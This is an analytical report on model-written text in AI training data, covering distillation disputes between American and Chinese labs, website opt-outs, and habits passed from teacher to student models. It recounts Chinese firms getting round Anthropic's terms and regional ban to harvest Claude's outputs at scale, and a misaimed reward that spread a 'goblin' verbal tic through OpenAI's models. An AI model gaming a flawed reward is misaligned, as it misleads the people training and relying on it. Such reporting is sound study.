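In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included synthetic data in the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek has an interest in this explanation, because others have accused it of taking the answers from OpenAI directly. The mechanism is still plausible, so a model's resemblance to ChatGPT is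 weak evidence that its developer took answers directly from ChatGPT.

Estimates of how much of the new web is AI-written depend on whether they count pages that mix AI and human text. Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing, examined 900,000 pages that its crawler first found in April 2025. Its detector found some AI text on 74.2 per cent of them. It classed 2.5 per cent of all the pages as purely AI-written, 71.7 per cent as mixed and 25.8 per cent as purely human.

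Graphite, another search-marketing firm, analysed 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025. It counted an article as AI-written only if a detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By November 2024, AI-written articles were as common as human-written ones, and their share then stopped growing. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 per cent of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. With those error rates, a measured share of 50 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 48 per cent, so these errors hardly affect the result. The detector may be less accurate, though, on text from other models or on drafts that a person has edited.

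Even if half of new articles are AI-written, the share in a training set may be different. A Common Crawl snapshot includes many pages from before 2022, along with shops, forums and manuals that Graphite left out. Filtering then changes the mix, and a quality classifier that gives high scores to tidy explanatory prose could easily raise the AI-written share. Both measurements are also from the first half of 2025.

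### What developers leave out

The makers of the strongest models describe their training data without giving quantities. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 briefly lists public internet text, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a similar list that includes data the company generated internally. Neither card gives a number of tokens for any source or identifies the models that wrote the synthetic data.

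Reports on models with public weights contain more detail, but they also tend to omit how much synthetic data was used or which model produced it. Qwen3's pretraining data included "trillions" of synthetic tokens out of 36 trillion, which could be 6 per cent of the total or more than half. Moonshot does not name the model that rewrote training data for K2, and Google does not name Gemma's teacher model. But Nvidia and the Allen Institute publish their synthetic data and name the models that produced it. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier.

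Huang and colleagues argue that secrecy about distillation distorts the science as well. They suggest that many groups racing to match o1 may have claimed technical progress while hiding that they simply relied on o1's answers. They proposed scoring each replication attempt on how much of its data, method and code it made public. They also withheld part of their own work, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

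### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. Other companies are less strict. Since July 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama models has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's output, provided that the new model's name begins with "Llama". Distillation itself is not illegal, and these terms are contracts, so they do not bind someone who merely finds a chatbot's answer on a web page. Competitors who do sign up can still copy the output, just as a crawler can still copy a website whose terms forbid it.

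On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" while training the successor to R1. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

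On 23 February, Anthropic published its own account, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These exchanges broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China. Most concerned programming, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks. DeepSeek's included requests for Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer could use those scores for reinforcement learning without putting any of Claude's prose in the student model's training text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

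The accusations grew over the summer. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). By September Anthropic was describing operations by seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi's, according to the American radio station WDEZ.

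If each of the 29 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 58 billion tokens. That is under 0.2 per cent of what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3, but seven times the data Microsoft used to turn Phi-4 into a reasoning model. Collection on this scale could make a large difference to fine-tuning but almost none to the bulk of pretraining.

Anthropic's records of accounts and network traffic are strong evidence of who sent the prompts, and in MiniMax's case the timing also matched the company's public product plans. But Anthropic cannot tell from these records which answers a company kept or how much they improved its models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its post it uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

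In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also alleged that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, so that the text is less useful as training data.

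The advisory doesn't publish the evidence for its conclusions, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists 12 models as sources of data that DeepSeek took between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before listed models such as Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were public. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, all after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so training on its output hardly extracts restricted capabilities. These errors don't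 clear the companies, but they make the advisory an unreliable source on which models were trained on which others' outputs.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges on 9 September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had made the same defence at talks in Chengdu in July. According to the official, they also said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

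The defence is correct about the technique, but the agencies' advisory had already called distillation legitimate and useful in research. The agencies object to the lack of permission and the scale. Sources also disagree about how much the practice has achieved. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require comparing the same model trained with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

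### American developers and Chinese models

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. This usually means using the models' weights. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, which it made by further training the weights of DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that R1 had avoided because of Chinese censorship.

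American developers have also trained on text written by Chinese models. The Allen Institute used reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ to train Olmo 3. For a 2025 update of Nemotron-CC, Nvidia used a Qwen3 model instead of Mistral NeMo to rewrite web pages. Nvidia also built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on some five million solutions written by DeepSeek's R1.

The Chinese ministry is therefore right that American companies distil Chinese models, but the companies have permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and Alibaba released these Qwen models under a licence that doesn't ban using them to train competing models. This makes the distillation legal, but it doesn't affect what the student model learns. If Alibaba and DeepSeek did train on answers from Claude and GPT, American models that learn from Qwen and R1 may be picking up traits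 of Claude and GPT indirectly.

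## Whether closed websites are what drives the use of model output

Many websites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, and developers' use of model-written text grew over the next two years. Despite the timing, the closures probably contributed only a little to this growth. Developers had stronger reasons to use model output, and most of those reasons would have applied even if the web had stayed fully open.

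### The argument from price

Closure is more common among the sites that supply the most training text. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. A developer that respects those rules has to buy a licence or go without the text. *Web Data Diminishes*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the fear that only wealthy developers will soon be able to afford timely, high-quality web data.

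Generated text, meanwhile, is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to market prices. Other estimates vary, with research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) finding a yearly decline of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on a harder one.

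To compare the two sources of text, write p for the price of generating one token, s for the share of generated tokens that survives filtering, F for a licence fee and T for the number of tokens the licence covers. Generating is cheaper when

$$\frac{p}{s} < \frac{F}{T}$$

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and the developer keeps half of the model's output. Usable text then costs $20 per million tokens, and 10 billion usable tokens cost $200,000. Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year to license Reddit's content. At $20 per million, that would buy 3 trillion usable tokens, about a fifth of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

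The published deals don't include T, so outsiders can't calculate the right-hand side exactly, but a rough estimate is enough for a newspaper. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times at least $20 million a year. If that covered 20 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, one year's fee would be $1,000 per million tokens, 50 times the price of the generated text. The fee probably buys more than training data, such as the right to show passages to users, but even if this estimate were ten times too high, the newspaper's text would still cost more than generated text.

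Generated text is far cheaper than licensed text, but that doesn't establish that website closures caused its use, because most developers aren't choosing between those two. Most of the web is still open, and open text costs little more than the crawling and filtering. Nvidia and Moonshot also paid to have models rewrite pages they already had, so a lack of access to those pages can't have been the reason. The price of generated text would have fallen even without the closures. Roodman and Bye find rougher evidence of the same rate of decline going back to November 2021, well before the wave of closures.

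The formula also treats generated and licensed tokens as interchangeable. They may be for algebra problems, but a model can't generate the result of an election that took place after its training.

### What obeying the opt-outs costs a model

Closed websites can push developers toward model output only if models perform worse without the closed text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured this effect as the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training data obeys websites' opt-outs. They removed from FineWeb-Edu the pages whose sites, as of January 2025, used robots.txt to block AI crawlers on a list of 11. This cut the number of tokens by 8 per cent. The sites that lost the most documents mostly covered news, science and technology, or health.

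The first experiment compared models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test with two answer options, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test, it trails by 0.3 points. Both differences are small enough to be noise. On another test, with five options, both models scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing, so that test could not have revealed a gap.

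Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant data, which took out another 4 per cent of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. Even questions about changing facts and political claims showed no drop. This may be because other sites republish a lot of news. Obeying the opt-outs reduced the share of documents containing a long passage that matched the New York Times only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent.

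The compliant model did worse than the other model on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead a model. It also correctly answered 27.5 per cent of four-option questions about New York Times articles, compared with 28.9 per cent for the other model and 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The second experiment was cheaper. The team took a model trained only on compliant text and continued its pretraining, either on more compliant text or on a mix that restored closed sites from one field. Restoring news or mathematics and science made no consistent difference. Restoring medical sites, including WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central, did so after long training:

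| Test | Total training tokens | Compliant text only | Medical sites restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio, public health and science | 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio, public health and science | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 |

PubMedQA has at most 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so a gain of 1.6 points could be chance. The gain on the second test makes a real effect more likely. But the effect may not be specific to medicine, because the restored medical sites held far more text than the others, with about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science.

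These results don't establish what happens in a commercial model. Larger models memorise more, so losing text may affect them more, and Fan and colleagues say their models were too small to test mathematical and scientific reasoning reliably. The January 2025 opt-outs predate Cloudflare's new settings and don't include restrictions in terms of service, which covered about half of all tokens in the 2024 audit. The first experiment also gave each model the same number of tokens, so it tested the loss of certain kinds of text. A developer that had already used all the text it could find would also have less text in total.

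Closing websites to AI probably does the most damage to models' knowledge of rare facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a revision of a test of short, obscure factual questions. The revision dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI use, which cut the test by 30 per cent, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. That is a large share compared with the 8 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens that opt-outs cover, although the two figures come from different collections of pages. Model output is a poor remedy for this loss, because a model can't pass on a fact it never learned.

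### Larger models trained on permitted text

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied the same filter at a much larger scale. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The team applied each site's January 2025 robots.txt even to older crawls, which removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The models came close to the best fully open models of the time. This shows that a competent large model can be built while obeying opt-outs, but the team did not train a matching model on the unfiltered data, so we don't know how much better it would have been. Several of the builders also worked on the compliance-gap study, and the project has an interest in compliance having little effect on performance.

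Filtering lowered scores more in fine-tuning. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed datasets with restrictive licences, along with material from providers such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, the average score across 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417. Most of the loss was on one general-knowledge exam, where the score halved, while several other scores rose slightly. Much of the filtering removed ready-made datasets because of their licences, which would have restricted their use even if no website had blocked crawlers.

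A stricter approach is to use only text that its owners have expressly released. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and computer code. They trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This shows that permitted text is enough to train a usable model, but because the Llama models date from 2023, it gives little evidence about whether such text is enough for the most advanced models.

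Developers would lose far more data if websites had to opt in. Apertus treats a missing robots.txt as consent. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Apertus 1.5* that excluding the known refusals removed about 2 per cent of the data, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt the team had on file would have removed about 96 per cent. If the law required opt-in, human text would be so scarce that closed websites could plausibly be the main reason developers use model output.

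### Other reasons to use model output

Some of the text that developers want was never common on the web, so opening every closed newspaper site wouldn't supply it. For example, people publish solutions to mathematics problems but rarely include all the false starts and corrections that developers want a reasoning model to learn from. A strong model can produce millions of solutions that include these steps, and a program can check the final answers.

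Generated text can also be better for training than the page it came from. Moonshot's rewritten text produced better training results than the original, although both contained the same facts, so the advantage came from the variety of wording. Results like this give developers a reason to generate text even when the original is free.

Chips are another constraint. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of research summaries, notes in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still outstrips supply. It puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Distillation saves computation, as Alibaba found with its small Qwen3 models, so developers with few chips have a good reason to train on the output of someone else's model. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the large rewriting projects, since generating trillions of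 tokens also takes many chips.

The amount of human text is limited too, whoever is allowed to crawl it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a forecast on this by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Closure brings that date forward, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much. If developers' use of text grows by a factor g each year, then removing a share f of the stock brings the date forward by

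$$\Delta t = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and a common rule of thumb is to increase the amount of text in proportion to the square root of computation. The text needed therefore grows by a factor (g) of about 2.1 a year. At that rate, closing 8 per cent of the stock brings the shortage forward by about six weeks, and closing a third by between six and seven months. The calculation ignores differences in quality, and the closed third could well contain the best text. Still, growth in demand affects the date of the shortage far more than closure does.

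### What else developers do when a site closes

Generating text is only one way developers can respond to closed websites. Large companies can buy licences, and less scrupulous developers can ignore the opt-out or go around it. *Web Data Diminishes* mentions Reddit's allegation that Perplexity collected Reddit posts through Google's search results. Copies made before the sites closed remain available, including in Common Crawl, and are good enough for anything that doesn't depend on recent events. Companies with popular chatbots can also train on their users' conversations.

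Developers can also get more text by filtering out less of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when computation is plentiful and data is scarce, sufficiently large models could tolerate even junk text and learn something from it. Filtering still helped when the computing budget was small. The first filters for Olmo 3 discarded most of the raw pool, so relaxing such filters could recover much more text than the opt-outs remove, though of lower average quality.

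Developers can license text, reuse old crawls or loosen their filters instead of generating text, so it is hard to say how much generated text any closure leads to.

Closing websites to crawlers can still add model-written text to training data, even if no AI developer chooses to generate it. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth serves AI-generated decoy pages to unwanted crawlers, so a crawler that ignores a site's no-crawl instructions may collect machine-written text instead of human writing. It is unknown how much of this text ends up in training sets, and a good filter might remove it.

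A larger effect may come from which sites stay open. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a 2026 study in which 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. If sites full of AI-written articles block crawlers as rarely as misinformation sites do, the AI-written share of open articles will rise. For example, if half of new articles were AI-written, and closure removed 30 per cent of the human-written articles and 5 per cent of the AI-written ones, about 58 per cent of the articles still open would be AI-written. These removal rates are invented for illustration, and it would be useful to measure the real ones.

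### Three predictions

The large synthetic datasets that developers describe consist mainly of mathematics, code, reasoning, instructions and general rewritten web pages. If closure were the main reason developers use model output, they should use it most in the subjects where the most sites are closed. News is near the top in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count of websites, which found that more than 14 per cent of news and politics sites, and of entertainment sites, fully barred GPTBot. Among news outlets rated high for accuracy, more than half did. Yet news has no category in the fine-tuning text for Apertus 1.5, where mathematics and reasoning make up 25.6 per cent of the examples and code and tool use 19.8 per cent. Medicine, where Fan and colleagues found their clearest gap, accounts for 7.3 per cent.

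Mathematics is partly closed, since Stack Exchange and several mathematics sites are among the 50 largest that Fan and colleagues filtered out. But price explains the pattern better. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics, faster than on the games they tested, and mathematical answers are easy to check, so in the formula above p is falling and s is high. Defenders of the closure theory could point out that nobody can synthesise fresh news, so substitution would never show up there. They would then have to accept that closure does not lead to model output in the most heavily closed subject.

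The few disclosures that allow a comparison suggest that developers who obey opt-outs rely on model output less than those who don't. If closed websites were driving its use, those who obey should rely on it more, because they lose more human text. Kandpal and colleagues, who required express permission, left out model-written text because it is unclear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Three datasets that models wrote, rewrote or translated at least in part (Nemotron-CC, SYNTH and FineTranslations) make up 4.5 per cent of the text in the first two pretraining stages of Apertus 1.5 and 13.1 per cent in the third. Other parts of the mix, such as Nvidia's code collection, may contain more model output. Microsoft's figure for Phi-4 was 55 per cent.

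Two careful public projects are a small sample, and a team that is cautious about copyright may be wary of both closed websites and model output. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter most but don't publish how much of their training data is synthetic.

The third prediction is about timing, and the record gives it limited support, because developers were training on model output before restrictions surged from mid-2023 to early 2024. In March 2023, a Stanford group trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. That June, Microsoft described phi-1, a programming model trained partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August. Nemotron-CC, Phi-4 and Qwen3 followed the surge, between December 2024 and April 2025, as the theory predicts. But models good enough to write useful training text became widely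 available in the same period, and their prices were falling, so the later growth would be expected with or without the closures.

Developers' own explanations also favour the other causes. In its Phi-4 report, Microsoft credits synthetic text with advantages such as clearer steps of reasoning, and rejects the idea that it is a cheap substitute for human text. Moonshot, in its report on Kimi K2, cites the limited supply of high-quality text in general but does not mention closed websites. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to avoid discussing websites that refused them, so their silence is only weak evidence against closure as a cause.

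Xu and colleagues, who built Apertus 1.5, added a text dataset for pretraining only if it improved results in a small trial, in which it replaced 30 per cent of the data in the last phase of training. For fine-tuning, they had an early version of the model attempt each checkable problem eight times. If it failed every time, they added a worked solution with step-by-step reasoning, some of it generated by models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Google and MiniMax. About 88 per cent of the problems in the largest mathematics set needed one, compared with 1 per cent of the instruction-following prompts. They also had models rewrite answers in a safety dataset because the originals refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones. In each case the team used model output because it improved the model, and they did so while obeying the opt-outs.

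## Traits that pass on in plain sight: style, identity, bias and refusals

Training on another model's text passes on habits along with skills, because the training program adds up the loss over every token. In a worked solution, an opening "Certainly" has the same weight as a digit in the answer. Suppose the teacher opens 60 per cent of its solutions that way, and the student gives that opening a probability of q. If all other openings count as one alternative, the average loss at the first word is

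$$L(q) = -0.6\,\ln q - 0.4\,\ln(1-q)$$

The training loss is about 1.82 when the student's probability of using the teacher's opening, q, is 0.05, and it falls to its minimum, about 0.67, at q = 0.6. Training therefore moves the student toward the teacher's opening even if the student could already solve every problem. Throwing out wrong solutions doesn't prevent this, because a program that checks answers this way looks only at the final number, not the prose around it.

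The loss also limits what passes on. The student trains only on the teacher's responses to the developer's prompts, so it sees few examples of habits that the teacher shows on other prompts, such as refusing certain political questions. Subliminal learning is an exception.

A teacher model can also pass on its preferences through the scores it gives. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers use strong models to write answers and to judge which of two answers is better.

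### The goblins in OpenAI's models

The best-documented spread of a verbal habit began with a badly aimed reward. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had taken on an oddly familiar tone, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the company was not alarmed.

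A larger rise came with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Those shares imply that Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as all other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. That explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but not in others. So OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

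This spread was measured inside one model. Both conditions use the same weights, so a reward given in one can change behaviour in the other without any distillation. The claim that the habit also passed through reused text is an inference. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and some of those answers become fine-tuning data. To support this, OpenAI reports finding many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

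The loop is plausible, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the new model directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could fine-tune two copies of the model, one with the creature examples and one without. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports the loop as established fact, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

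OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company instructed the model in Codex, its programming tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, does not give the model this instruction. It published a plot of creature words in GPT models' answers that confirmed the habit, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

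### Writing style

Most of a model's verbal habits are hard to notice, but a classifier can use many of them at once to identify the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of another 1,000 answers per model with 97.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9 per cent when they shuffled the words of each answer, which suggests that the models differ in vocabulary. It was 91.8 per cent on answers that another model had translated into Chinese, so the content differs as well.

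Sun and colleagues then ran two experiments on whether students pick up these habits. They fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told those copies apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

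The two Qwen copies differed only in the text they were trained on, so that text must have caused the difference in style. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between finished products. However, the students were small, and each learned from a single source, while commercial developers mix many sources.

Reasoning style can also pass from teacher to student. *ReasonOps* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies which of 12 models produced a piece of reasoning from the kinds of steps it contains. The classifier was right 79.9 per cent of the time, but it mistook DeepSeek's distilled Llama for the distilled Qwen in 41 per cent of cases, and the Qwen for the Llama in 29 per cent. Both students were trained on reasoning examples from the same teacher, R1, although their starting weights came from different companies.

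### Similar answers from different companies

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models to see what changes, so they compare the models' answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were 81 per cent similar on average, and the two models' descriptions of an iPhone case shared the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

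Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic data, so this is not necessarily evidence of distillation.

Part of the similarity comes from the method, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the method does not explain all of the similarity.

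Neither team collected answers from people. In the re-examination, 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison for centuries. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell how much of the agreement is specific to models.

Sun and colleagues tried to find each model's closest relative by leaving that model out, training the classifier on five others, and recording which of the five it chose for the missing model's answers. It assigned 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. But it also assigned 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which Microsoft had trained partly on GPT-4o's output, so a match does not show which model was trained on the other's output. The classifier also had to choose one of the five even if the missing model was related to none of them.

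Such resemblances have at least two other possible explanations. The models may have trained on the same web pages, including AI-written ones, or their developers may have rewarded the same polite, well-organised answers. The second explanation has limits, because developers' preferences also differ. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found safety disclaimers in 46 per cent of texts from Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.2 per cent of those from GPT-5.4 Mini.

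Comparing base models helps separate these explanations, because shared web pages would make models alike before any fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base versions of Llama and Qwen with 81.7 per cent accuracy and the finished assistants with 97.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the base models and the assistants received different prompts, but it suggests that pretraining accounts for some of the similarity and that fine-tuning made these two models less alike.

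A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model twice on the same questions, once with the suspected teacher's answers and once with answers from people, and then compare both students with the teacher on new questions. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They had a model score answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.10 while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.63. As a check, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model, and its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 to 4.22 between the first and third pass over the data. But they trained it on the evaluation data, so the rise may reflect memorised answers more than a general change in style.

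### Models that give another model's name

Some models answer "Who are you?" with the name of a competitor. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models eight such questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers, and the rate across all models was about 8 per cent. The wrong names were mostly ChatGPT and Claude. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer.

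Distillation is a common explanation for models giving the wrong name, and it is most persuasive when a model keeps giving the same one. When three of Moonshot's Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Anthropic's records of millions of exchanges attributed to Moonshot are separate evidence of distillation. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88 per cent of the time, but its answers covered more than a dozen identities, which looks more like a model that never learned its own name.

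Claude has said in Chinese that it was Qwen, and in Russian that it was DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. When an AI introduces itself on a Chinese web page, it is probably a Chinese chatbot, so a model could learn from such pages to introduce itself as Qwen in Chinese even if its developer never collected Qwen's answers.

Lee and colleagues' results also fit the web explanation. They used software that kept rewriting its questions to get past a model's stated identity. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B falsely identified itself as another known model in 21.1 per cent of attempts, and the finished assistant never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 28.8 per cent for the base version and 8.2 per cent for the assistant. A base model continues text, and the web is full of chatbots giving their names. Fine-tuning then teaches the assistant which name to use. Lee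 and colleagues instead concluded that base models show more distillation.

A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from another model, because its developer can replace "Claude" with that name in the collected answers before training on them.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested seven models in July 2026, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.AI), to see whether a model that calls itself Claude also behaves like Claude. Without instructions, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers. Three days later it did so in none of 40, possibly because Moonshot had changed something in its service. The researchers then added one line assigning an identity, such as Claude's, and measured how the responses changed. The table shows the share of responses with certain verbal habits in scenarios that tested honesty.

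| Model | Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

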